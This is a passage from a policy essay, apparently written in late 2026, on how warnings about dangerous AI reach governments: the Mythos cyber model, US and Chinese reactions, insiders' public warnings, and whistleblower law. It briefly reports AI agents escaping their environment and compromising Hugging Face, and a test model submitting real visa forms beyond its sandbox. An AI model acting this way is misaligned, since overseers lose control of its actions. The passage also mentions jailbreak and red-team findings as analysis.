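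That is a reasonable motive, and many people who favour confidential reports would want a short delay so that defenders can catch up. But the dispute with the Pentagon makes the motive hard to accept at face value. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other companies' models with similar abilities, and Hegseth celebrated the letter as proof that he had been right to throw Anthropic out. The order may also have hindered work on fixing the safeguards, since it barred Anthropic's own foreign researchers, some of whom the company may have needed for that work.

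The restrictions also hindered parts of the government. *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported on 24 June that they had reached the NSA. Two days later Lutnick allowed a list of trusted organisations, their foreign staff and Anthropic's own foreign staff to use Mythos 5 again. Antipov writes that the government eventually lifted the ban on foreigners.

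Amazon's report is the clearest example here of a confidential warning causing a government to act. Officials heard about a specific weakness in a product, and soon afterwards the product was off the market. Their legal authority was plausible but untested, and they acted without first persuading Congress or the public. The example is also uncomfortable because Amazon develops its own AI models, is a major investor in Anthropic, and sells it computing. Officials had to judge a technical claim from a company with several interests in the outcome, and Anthropic says they got it wrong.

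### How China heard about it

Chinese commentators reacted within a day of Anthropic's announcement. Translations in ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos* show that most took the company's claims seriously. An article in the technology outlet GeekPark described Anthropic's approach as telling the world what the model can do while refusing to let it do it. The Franck Report had warned of something similar in 1945, arguing that the most useful thing a rival could learn was that the bomb worked. Project Glasswing kept the model from China but still revealed that it worked.

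Analysts in China at the consulting firm IDC thought Glasswing would leave the country worse off. Chinese banks, hospitals and power companies use much of the same open-source software as American ones, and Mythos had found serious flaws in it. Glasswing's members could learn about those flaws and fix them, while Chinese companies would have to find them on their own. Patches to open-source software are public, so China would eventually get some of the benefit, but anyone can also study a new patch to find the flaw and attack systems that lack it.

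Withholding Mythos might also slow a race. An article in Founder Park, GeekPark's sister publication, argued that if the best American models were no longer on sale, weaker companies could not train their own models on those models' answers, and would struggle even to find out how the best models solved problems.

Chinese officials said little in public about Mythos, but Bloomberg reported in August that they were privately anxious about it. According to The Next Web's *China champions open AI to the world*, which relays Bloomberg's report, they feared that the United States could turn the model into an offensive weapon and were drafting possible countermeasures, such as sanctions or a listing of American AI companies. The Standard's *China fears US uses AI models as weapons ahead of Xi's visit* adds that they questioned why Anthropic had denied China the model even for normal purposes.

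China's fear was reasonable given the reports about the NSA. The June order's clearinghouse and the patches for hospitals would not have calmed it, because China could not use the clearinghouse and could not confirm that the Americans were working only on defence. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* had recommended sending a reassuring signal, but the NSA's reported work sent the opposite one.

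Trump also raised competition with China when he was asked about tighter controls on AI. He said that the country had to be careful not to restrict its companies so much that "all of a sudden, we come in second to China".

### Calls for a Chinese Mythos

Zhou Hongyi, founder of the cybersecurity company 360 Security Technology, made the loudest call for a Chinese equivalent. He called Mythos a "cyber nuclear weapon" and said China had to develop its own, according to OODA Loop's *China’s cybersecurity industry needs its own Mythos model, 360 founder warns*. In June he presented two systems at a conference in Beijing, one to look for flaws and one to automate defence. "We cannot afford to wait," he said in a speech that The Decoder quotes.

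360 claimed that the flaw-hunting system Tulongfeng had found 3,432 vulnerabilities, of which Chinese authorities had confirmed 105. Reuters could not verify the figures. According to Quartz (2026), Zhou admitted that Chinese models were still 20% to 30% behind in basic ability. He said that 360 made up for this by combining several models with its own data and security expertise. He compared this to organising a professional team, and the American approach to raising a genius hacker.

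Anthropic's warning did not start this race, because 360 was already using AI to find software flaws. Insurance Journal's *China’s 360 Hunts Software Flaws With AI, Echoing Mythos* (2026) reported on 24 April that the company had "in recent months" announced an AI system that had found close to 1,000 unknown flaws. 360 could not have built such a system in the two weeks after Anthropic's announcement. Zhou had also been making his argument for years. In 2018, as it-daily's *AI vulnerability scanning* recounts, he said that whoever mastered automated flaw-finding would have the advantage in both attack and defence. Zhou stood to gain from official alarm, as did Paul Harteck, who told the German army about fission partly because it had money for research.

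His work also matters because Chinese law requires companies and researchers to report software flaws confidentially to the authorities before making them public. In effect, the best research goes to state intelligence.

Other Chinese developers were catching up by more ordinary means. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) pointed out that in June, while the Trump administration was still debating how to release Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the start-up Z.ai released GLM-5.2, an open model that matched Anthropic's Opus 4.8 at working independently on long tasks. The same month, Z.ai co-founder Jie Tang told Elon Musk online that China would have a model as good as Mythos by the end of the year, according to ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*.

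These statements show that Chinese companies treated Mythos as the standard to reach, but they are much weaker evidence that the Chinese state sped up. None of this reporting describes Beijing giving 360 or Z.ai extra money, chips or orders because of Mythos, and Z.ai would surely have wanted to match the best American model whatever Anthropic had said about it.

### Beijing considers its own limits

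The Chinese government's most concrete response was to consider controls like the American ones. Knobloch's *Beijing considering restricting access to China's leading AI models*, citing Reuters, reports that the Commerce Ministry met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai in June to discuss limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models. Nusca's *China mulls limiting foreign access to advanced AI models* (2026) adds that the talks covered both open-source models and unreleased ones. Trivium China's *Beijing considers limiting access to advanced models* (2026) gives analysts' view that Beijing had watched Washington take control of Mythos and wanted a similar power. Semafor wrote of a "silicon curtain" around both countries' best technology.

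Later in July, according to TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology*, the ministry was considering rules that would stop foreigners from downloading the weights of the most advanced models but still let them use those models online. It was also considering limits on sending AI training data abroad. The aim was to keep strategically important technology from moving overseas or coming under Western ownership.

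It is unclear how much of this goes back to Mythos. By July the two countries had also quarrelled over chips and over Chinese companies training on the outputs of American models. But the talks began in June, the same month as the American export letter, and Washington's example explains them more directly than a private briefing in March.

Controls like these do not obviously make a race worse. A government that stops its companies from giving away their most dangerous models keeps those models from criminals as well as rivals. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams that know less about each other's abilities sometimes take fewer risks. But the controls will also make it harder for each side to check whether its fears about the other are justified, and *The Manhattan Trap* and similar arguments for cooperation depend on some way to check.

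Beijing also showed signs of caution. Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI guardrails when they met in May. In a speech in Shanghai in July, Xi called for technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response, and for AI to stay under human control. ChinaTalk's writers disagreed about how China would handle its first Mythos-level model. One thought it 65% likely that China would release the model in stages, starting with ministries and trusted companies. Another thought the state would most likely keep it secret.

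### The briefing, the announcement and the model

If Anthropic had made its April announcement without briefing anyone beforehand, officials would have learned about Mythos a few weeks later. The meeting with the banks might have taken place some days later, and CISA would have had less time to prepare. The White House did not consider reviewing models until May, so it would probably have done much the same. The private briefing therefore seems to have helped defence a little and to have had little effect on the race. Whether it helped even the banks is uncertain, because the press had been reporting the warning for more than a week when the banks' chief executives met Bessent and Powell.

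Most of the warnings' effect on China came from the public warning rather than the private briefings. The Chinese commentary of April responded to what Anthropic had published, and Zhou's speeches relied on Mythos being famous. If Anthropic had briefed officials but announced nothing, Chinese companies would have had less to react to, as long as the secret held. It probably wouldn't have held, because the briefings leaked in March and Glasswing needed the help of about 50 organisations.

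If Anthropic had given no warning and kept the model to itself, governments would still have faced the same decisions by the early summer, possibly after an attack and without the patches that Glasswing produced. OpenAI had a comparable model about a month later, and its GPT-5.5-Cyber alarmed Washington further. 360 was already using AI to find flaws. Michael Sulmeyer, a former Pentagon official whom Klare quotes, thought that China was "already racing" to get these abilities and might be closer than many American policymakers hoped.

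The arrival of several models like Mythos explains most of what governments did in 2026. Anthropic's quarrel with the Pentagon and a US policy of racing China that dated from 2025 explain some of the rest. These estimates are rough, because the people who know why Trump signed the memorandum or why Beijing summoned Chinese companies have mostly spoken anonymously or not at all.

The NSA's use of Mythos is the hardest outcome to trace to a cause. The agency would have known what to want from a description of Mythos, but it could look for weak points in Chinese networks only because it had the model. According to one of Axios' sources, the NSA was among the organisations to which Anthropic had given restricted access. An employee acting alone could have sent the same warning, but could not have given the model to the NSA or to the banks and software companies that needed it to protect themselves.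 The NSA might still have asked Anthropic for the model after such a warning.

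## The public warnings of September 2026 and Washington's reply

In the late summer of 2026, people at the leading AI companies publicly warned that their companies might soon lose control of what they were building. Many of them wanted the US government to help the whole industry slow down. The treasury secretary and the president soon replied publicly.

A public warning can't leak and officials can't bury it, so it avoids two of the ways a confidential report can backfire. These warnings were also about loss of control, the danger Karnofsky had thought least likely to set off a race. They are therefore a fairly favourable test of whether a public warning can overcome officials' worries about rivals.

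### What the insiders said

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced on X on 8 September that he was leaving Anthropic. He did not want to contribute to what he saw as a race between the two companies to build systems that might be impossible to control. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote in a post quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*.

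Coxon was fairly junior. *'Gambling with our lives'* (Gold, Goillandeau and Goldman, 2026) reports that his posts gained attention after a more senior colleague, Evan Hubinger, agreed with them. Hubinger leads Anthropic's research on alignment, meaning how to make AI systems do what people intend. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. (Gold and colleagues reported the figure as under 10%, but Axios quotes the post itself.) He thought Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. He soon added that, according to the company's risk report, present models have little chance of gaining that kind of power.

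Two days before Coxon resigned, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". In August, OpenAI's own AI agents had escaped their intended environment and compromised Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and the company had paused parts of its work on frontier models. By early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit and called its culture "broken" (*OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns*, Digital Market Reports, 2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when it needs to.

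The same companies were also announcing their most impressive results. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. On the day Coxon resigned, it announced that an even more powerful, unreleased model had proved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which are among the most famous in mathematics. An official who followed the news that week learned that AI might soon be uncontrollable and that it was getting much more powerful. So even a warning about loss of control came with a reason to want the technology, though that reason came mostly from the companies' announcements.

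### What they asked for

Very few of these insiders wanted the United States to stop alone. In *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter of 28 July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. By September the letter had nearly 1,400 signatures.

Anthropic had explained in June why a slowdown would need such tools. According to Goldstein's *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, the company said that several well-funded developers in several countries would have to stop on the same terms, and each would have to be able to verify that the others had stopped. Anthropic admitted that this would be harder than past arms control. Training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, and a developer that secretly continued could take the lead.

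Goldstein, who writes for the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks the company still understated the difficulty. It never mentions China when discussing how to manage self-improving AI. He doubts that Beijing would join a pause, because he thinks it has shown interest in safeguards mainly to reduce the American advantage.

The chief executives took a similar position to their staff. Sam Altman of OpenAI suggested in July that companies might have to pace development to give society time to adapt. Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for a slowdown in September, with support from Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk. Amodei opposes a general pause, but in November his *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed a law that would require risk assessments and outside testing, put evaluators inside the companies, and let the government block risky training. Developers would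 also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

The wait Amodei proposes is about as long as the voluntary 90-day review that Trump abandoned in May, but Amodei wants his rules to be law. David Sacks, now an adviser to Trump, dismissed the plan as "regulatory capture", meaning rules that the biggest companies shape to suit themselves.

Sacks has an interest in the argument too, but the suspicion has some basis. Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who often criticises the industry, pointed out that OpenAI had worked to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in several states. Goldstein mentions reports that Anthropic had placed half a dozen engineers at the National Security Agency for offensive hacking work in the same month that it called for a verified slowdown. An official could reasonably wonder how much restraint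 these companies wanted. The objection is weaker against Coxon, who had given up his job, and it has no bearing on whether the danger is real.

### "The Chinese won't pause"

On 8 September, the day Coxon resigned, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave the administration's clearest argument against a pause. "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," he said. If China pulled ahead in AI, he added, "then nothing else matters". He was probably responding to the general debate rather than to Coxon.

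More evidence of danger would do little to change Bessent's mind, because he treated the chance of Chinese restraint as zero. In the trust dilemma described earlier, a state that is sure its rival will race has a reason to stop only if it thinks two countries racing is much more dangerous than one.

To persuade Bessent, an insider would therefore need evidence that China might stop, or a way to check whether it had. Coxon and Pachocki knew a great deal about OpenAI and Anthropic, but they had not learned from their jobs what Beijing would agree to.

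Bessent's reply is incomplete, though. Coxon had complained about a race between two American companies, and Washington could slow both of them without asking Beijing for anything, at least while they were ahead. Goldstein thinks they are ahead, mainly because they have more computing power, but he warns that China is determined to catch up. The main disagreement is about how much of its lead the United States can give up for safety, and Bessent's answer implies that it can't give up any.

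President Trump went further than Bessent, who had left room for the danger to be real. On 14 September, Trump called the recent concerns a "hoax" and said that efforts to limit the technology were part of a "SICK conspiracy", according to Global News' *Trump calls recent concerns about AI risks a “hoax”*. If he meant what he said, evidence about China would not help either.

Unlike Szilard in 1945, the insiders of September 2026 knew within a week what the administration's objections were, and so did voters and legislators.

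### Trump and Xi

Trump soon had a chance to find out what China would accept, when he met Xi Jinping in Washington. They met on 24 September (ABC News, *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?*, 2026), and their talks ended the next day.

Accounts differ on how much Trump and Xi achieved at their summit. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports an agreement to create a line of communication about AI safety. Mills (2026), in *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*, describes a promise to continue a dialogue and to discuss how to notify each other about incidents. Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, said there were "no specific new AI developments". The two governments seem to have agreed to keep talking about how they might warn each other, but not to have set up a way to do so yet.

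Trump and Xi did not agree to slow AI development. Al Jazeera's *Trump hails ‘very productive’ talks with China’s Xi* (2026) reports that both had rebuffed calls to do so from inside the American industry. Xi repeated his July statement that AI should stay under human control. Trump said he meant to leave regulation of advanced AI "exactly where it is", and named the Department of Justice as the main safeguard.

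The meeting only weakly supports Bessent's prediction that China would not pause. Neither country was offering to pause, so the meeting doesn't show what China would have done if the United States had seriously offered a pause that each side could verify.

The channel could still prove important. Analysts in The News International's *Was AI the real breakthrough at Xi-Trump summit?* (2026) thought it might matter more than the extended tariff truce. If it works, each government will hear about some of the other's accidents and have to guess slightly less than American officials did about Germany's bomb programme.

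### An accord and a new name

On 29 September, fifteen days after he called the concerns a hoax, Trump hosted the heads of the largest AI companies at the White House. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed a voluntary safety accord. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, says it covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarizes the terms more critically: "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

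Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no legal obligations, as Kanchwala notes in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to turn it into regulation.

On the same day, Trump signed an executive order to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence", according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026). He had told the United Nations the week before that "super intelligence" would be the new name in all US government documents. The order binds federal agencies, but the government placed no equally binding obligation on AI companies that day.

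The public warnings probably influenced the accord's subject and timing, though it is hard to say how much. Some voluntary arrangement was already on the way. Officials had met several of the companies in August to discuss reviewing models before release, under the order that Trump signed in June. But that review was mainly about hacking ability, and many of its standards were to be classified. The accord deals with how companies control their own models, which is much closer to what worried Coxon, Hubinger and Pachocki, and the companies made their promises in front of cameras.

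### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) quotes Trump's statement that the task force would protect Americans' interests and coordinate federal work "to ensure that America continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence". Its other leaders are Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff. According to Carter's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (2026), Bessent and Vice President Vance are also members.

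The Force's first case came from Anthropic, which disclosed in October that a model in testing had submitted real forms on a State Department website after a practice copy failed to load. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, counts 20 incomplete visa applications, none of which the department processed. The Force responded that developers must disclose such incidents immediately, and its leaders warned that delay and "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated".

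The Super Intelligence Force held its first official meeting on 15 October and adopted a charter, which started a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle the technology. According to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), the members asked the president's science advisers for a report on AI risk, covering cybersecurity, biosecurity and control of models. They did not discuss any new laws or rules. *The national intelligence chief steering AI* (Gold, 2026) describes the Force as relying on existing law to get companies to behave responsibly. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that Clayton might also let the industry set up its own body to write safety and security standards.

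At a second meeting with the companies, on 3 December, the Force added deadlines to the accord. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026), each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls by 31 December. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee that reviews compliance.

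Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) reports Semafor's view that the meeting "adds heft" to the accord. It adds some, because a company without an auditor on 1 January will have visibly broken a promise. But the auditors have no deadline for finishing, and a company could meet every deadline while training larger models as fast as it can. The promises cover whether companies check their work, but not the extra time the insiders had also requested for doing so.

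The Force also shows that even when an insider warns the public, a security agency can end up receiving the warning. Michael, who is designing the system for companies to report breaches and other incidents, works for the department that declared Anthropic a supply chain risk in February. Clayton oversees the intelligence agencies. They may have the expertise and secrecy that Kolt and colleagues wanted in a recipient, but a body whose first stated purpose is to keep America in the lead is poorly placed to judge whether America should slow down.

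### Who else heard

The September warnings also reached people whom no insider would have thought to brief.

One group was local politicians. On 5 October Coxon testified before the New York City Council that the leading companies don't know how to stop AI systems from pursuing goals their developers never gave them, and that the companies were being "extremely reckless given the stakes", according to the Jamaica Observer's *‘Reckless’ AI firms can’t control models, says whistleblower* (2026). A city council has little power over how OpenAI trains a model, but its members can question a witness in public and put the answers on record.

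In Congress, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September. Reason magazine, which opposes the bill, reports in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) that it would outlaw superintelligent AI, pause advanced AI development and create a federal department for AI. It has not become law. In November, Casar said a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, was a priority for the next Congress. Legislators can write a bill without an insider's help, but they can't easily defend it in public with evidence they have seen only in a classified briefing.

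Foreign governments could also read the warnings, which matters because in the race model described earlier, warning only the leading side did not make that side safer. On 23 November, António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, called for countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight. A week later the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for an agreement that humans must always keep control of AI, and said Britain would pursue this agreement during its G20 presidency in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office published his appeal as *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026).

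The Sanders and Casar bill, the council hearing and the British and UN appeals don't yet bind anyone. It is also unclear how many of them were prompted by the warnings from Coxon and the others. Guterres and Burnham had many other reasons to worry about AI by November, including OpenAI's escaped agents. The Federal Trade Commission confirmed in October that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, and it can compel them to answer, but it began that inquiry in the summer, before the warnings.

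### Speed, money and rules

The available figures show no clear change in the pace of the race after the warnings. People who worry that such warnings worsen the race might have expected it to speed up, because the administration's statements afterward were about staying ahead.

In June Anthropic reported that the length of the tasks its models could reliably complete alone was doubling roughly every four months. In November METR, an organisation that tests AI models, found a doubling time of about 3.6 months on its own tasks, which are mostly software (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). The two measures differ, and the gap between the results is too small to count as acceleration, but it is not a slowdown either.

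Spending has risen sharply, but not because of anything that happened in September. The 2026 plans that Fortune reported for Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta in *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026) total as much as $740 billion. Tom's Hardware puts the four companies' 2025 spending at about $410 billion. Earlier in 2026, Tom's Hardware had already reported that they would spend $725 billion that year, so the total has grown only slightly since then. Companies order chips and start building data centres long before the centres open, so any effect of the warnings, or of Washington's reply, would take more than three months to appear.

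No new federal rule limits how fast an American company may train a model or requires it to prove that it can control one, the changes the insiders most wanted. A binding AI rule that took effect on 19 November is aimed at China. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, it requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. Washington had been tightening chip controls for years, so the warnings probably didn't cause this rule. It may slow Chinese developers, and with them the race, but it places no requirements on the companies that Coxon and Robinson had left.

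## What happens to a report made through official channels

Anthropic could brief senior officials about Mythos, and Amazon's chief executive could tell them about a jailbreak himself. An ordinary employee who wants to warn the government usually has to send a report to an agency and wait. The law determines which agencies the employee can safely write to, which dangers qualify, and whether anyone has to reply.

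### Three sets of rules

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. In the EU, the 2019 Whistleblower Directive protects people who report breaches of EU law, and since August 2026 it has covered breaches of the AI Act. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises the most powerful models, opened an online tool for anonymous reports in November 2025. The U.S. Senate's AI Whistleblower Protection Act is still a bill.

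| | California (SB 53) | European Union | US bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who may receive a report** | State attorney general, any "federal authority", managers, colleagues who can investigate | National authorities, the AI Office, the employer | Regulators, law enforcement, the attorney general, members of Congress, the employer |
| **What counts** | Danger from a "catastrophic risk", or a breach of SB 53 | A breach of EU law | A breach of federal law, weak security against theft, or failure to respond to a "substantial and specific danger" |
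| **Must the recipient act or answer?** | No | National authorities must follow up and reply, usually within three months | No |
| **Who else may see it** | State legislature, governor, federal government, other state agencies | Other authorities that need it, usually without the sender's name | The bill sets no limits |
| **Does the law protect going public?** | Not explicitly | Yes, under certain conditions | No |

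Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the American bill in May 2025, and the Senate sent it to a committee. A year later, the tracking site Legisletter's *S. 1792* page still showed no further action. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* reports that 22 groups had nevertheless written to the committee's chairman in support. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Sayidali and colleagues thought the protections had their best chance of a vote this way, because Congress has to pass a defence bill every year. By early December, neither version had become law.

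Other bills have offered whistleblowers less reliable protection. The Great American AI Act, a draft from two House members, combined whistleblower protections with a three-year limit on state AI laws, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The July version of a later bill, the FRONTIER Act, seems to have dropped the protections. *Congress moves at tech pace* criticises this change, calling the protections the best-designed part of the earlier draft.

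### The power-station report in California

Suppose the researcher with the power-station model works in California and the company broke no law by building it. In that case, SB 53 protects employees who report the danger only if their job includes "assessing, managing, or addressing" the risk of critical safety incidents. Someone who tests models for dangerous abilities almost certainly qualifies. A colleague who happened to see the results might not, and a contractor who ran the tests doesn't. An analysis for the California Assembly lists the removal of contractors among the changes to the bill. In *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, Winshell (2025) blames late amendments for narrowing who is eligible.

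The danger also has to be large enough. The California Legislature defined a catastrophic risk as one that could, in a single incident, kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. A long power cut might do either, but the researcher might struggle to show this in advance. New York protects employees who report a significant danger to even one person.

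A further condition is that a cyberattack counts only if the model carries it out with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that an attack that a person directs doesn't qualify, however much harm it does. The researcher is therefore fairly well protected when reporting that the model might attack a power station on its own, but not when reporting that a criminal could tell it to. The second danger seems more likely, and officials could do more about it, by helping power companies patch their systems.

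SB 53 also excludes any risk from the "lawful activity of the federal government". If the researcher mainly fears that a spy agency will use the model to break into foreign power stations, the protection for reporting catastrophic risks doesn't apply. The law also doesn't apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal body. It therefore gives insiders some of its weakest protection when they report militarization.

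The researcher may do better to look for a promise the company has broken. SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them, and prohibits materially false statements about catastrophic risk. LawAI concludes that the law protects any employee who reports a violation of these rules, including one who doesn't work on safety. If the company's framework promises strong safeguards before the company widely uses a model like this one internally, and managers have ignored that promise, the researcher can report the violation without having to prove that 50 people might die.

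The report would go to the attorney general, who doesn't have to investigate it or reply. LawAI also finds that the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when nobody has broken the law. The state's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the companies' own incident reports, has no clear power to make a company change its behaviour. Under SB 53, a large developer must give safety staff an anonymous internal channel and show the reports to its directors every quarter. It must also send monthly updates to anyone who uses the channel, so the researcher could hear more from the company that dismissed the finding than from the state.

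California's attorney general may pass the report to the state legislature, the governor, other state agencies or the federal government. Before doing so, officials must consider risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security, but they don't need the researcher's permission. The report could therefore reach the Pentagon even if the researcher went to the state to avoid that. The public would learn very little, since employees' reports are exempt from the state's public records law. From January 2027 the attorney general must publish an annual summary with anonymous, combined figures.

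If the company retaliates, the researcher can sue. Once they show that the report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove that it would have dismissed them anyway. The state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, which is trivial for a company with revenue above $500 million. The law's effect will depend largely on how California carries it out, and Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expects those choices to affect AI governance well beyond the state.

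### The same report in Europe

The EU protects people who report breaches of its law, but not those who report a danger that breaks no rule. The AI Act brings more dangers under the law by requiring the developer of a general-purpose model that poses a systemic risk to assess and reduce that risk. The EU's code of practice for such models lists help with cyberattacks as a risk to manage. If the company plans to sell the power-station model in Europe and carries on without adequate safeguards, the researcher may have a breach to report, even though the same conduct is lawful in the United States. The AI Act may not apply if the company will only use the model internally.

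Under the directive, a national authority must acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months, or six in justified cases. The feedback could be that the authority has closed the file, but even that would tell the researcher more than Szilard learned about his petition in 1945. The AI Office's tool also lets anonymous senders receive updates and answer questions. But the directive's deadlines apply to national authorities, so it is less clear what someone can do if the AI Office takes too long.

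The European directive's rules on going public are its most useful part for an insider who doubts the authority that would receive the report. The directive protects people who publish after the authorities have failed to take appropriate action in time. It also protects people who go straight to the public because they reasonably believe that there is an imminent or obvious danger to the public interest, or that an official report has little chance of working, for example because the authority may be colluding with the wrongdoer. An employee could argue that an agency with its own plans for the model was a poor recipient, but they would have to defend that judgement in court.

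The AI Act excludes AI systems used exclusively for military or national security purposes, and the directive leaves the protection of classified information to other laws. Most leading developers are also American, so an employee in San Francisco might be able to send a report to the AI Office but could hardly rely on a European court to reinstate them if they were fired for it.

### The same report under the American bill

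The American bill fits the power-station example better than SB 53 does. It sets no minimum number of deaths and applies whether a person or the model directs the attack. The researcher would need to reasonably believe that the company had failed "to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. Management has heard the finding and plans to carry on, so the researcher has a strong case. If the company had locked the model away and warned the power companies, there might be nothing to report.

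The bill covers independent contractors and former employees as well as current staff. Someone fired for reporting could get their job back with double the pay they had missed, and no employment contract could remove these rights. But Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, find that the bill might not protect some outside evaluators of frontier models, or employees who report violations of state AI law. For example, it might not protect an employee who told a federal regulator that their company had broken SB 53.

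California law and the U.S. Senate bill also protect reports to different sets of recipients, which matters for a race. California protects reports to any "federal authority", which on its face includes the NSA but, LawAI warns, may not include members of Congress. The Senate bill expressly protects reports to any member of Congress, to regulators and to law enforcement. It probably doesn't protect reports to an intelligence agency that neither regulates companies nor enforces the law. The bill would therefore encourage the researcher to write to people who can hold a hearing or open an investigation, which is an advantage, but it wouldn't stop those people from forwarding the report to the NSA.

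### Waiting for an answer

OpenAI staff have already tried the official route. In May 2024 the news site Vox revealed that OpenAI was pressing departing employees to sign agreements never to criticise it, and that those who refused risked losing their vested shares, which they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo had refused, putting about 85% of his family's net worth at risk. OpenAI contacted him within three hours of the article, and the next day Sam Altman said the company would not cancel anyone's vested shares.

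That July, insiders complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, that OpenAI's agreements illegally stopped employees from warning regulators. AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, says in *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo* that it has found no public record of any direct action on the complaint.

The comparison isn't entirely fair to the SEC. OpenAI had already withdrawn its most restrictive terms before the complaint arrived, and a regulator may investigate for a long time without announcing anything. The complaint also helped draw the attention of five senators, who wrote to Altman that month, but they had seen the press coverage too, so it is hard to say how much the complaint achieved by itself. Both disclosures were about contracts, so they don't show how quickly a regulator would respond to a dangerous model.

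A regulator can do little about a lawful danger outside its authority. LawAI found that no federal body had established jurisdiction over catastrophic AI risks. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills that would change this by creating a regulator in the Commerce Department and giving the government power to block dangerous models. None of them would override stronger state laws. The SAFE AI Act, the strongest of the three, would also put government evaluators inside the companies, where they might learn of the power-station result without anyone reporting it. But most of its measures would not take effect until 18 months after it passed.

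Congress could also require the company itself to report the danger. PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026) describes a June proposal to make developers report dangerous capabilities. This would spare the researcher much personal risk, provided the company recognised the danger and told the truth about it.

### A study that stayed unpublished

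Even findings the government commissioned can go unpublished. In October 2024, a few dozen researchers spent two days at a security conference in Virginia trying to make AI systems misbehave. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops technical standards for the United States, helped organise the exercise. The researchers found 139 new ways to make the systems do things they shouldn't, such as leaking personal data. They also found that some risk categories in NIST's own guidance were too vague to use.

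Wired reported in August 2025, in *Inside the US Government's Unpublished Report on AI Safety*, that NIST had finished a report on the exercise near the end of the Biden administration but hadn't published it. Anonymous sources told Wired this was one of several AI documents NIST held back for fear of clashing with the incoming Trump administration. One source said it had become difficult to publish papers even under Biden. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan later called for much the same kind of exercise.

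If those sources are right, the new government didn't have to order the suppression, because officials guessed what their next superiors would dislike. The damage was probably modest. Companies lost a useful guide to testing, but the exercise uncovered nothing like the power-station model, and the participants already knew the results. A confidential report from one employee would be much easier to lose, since perhaps only two or three officials would know it existed. An insider who reports shortly before an election or change of leadership should probably send the report to more than one office.

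### What a thief could learn

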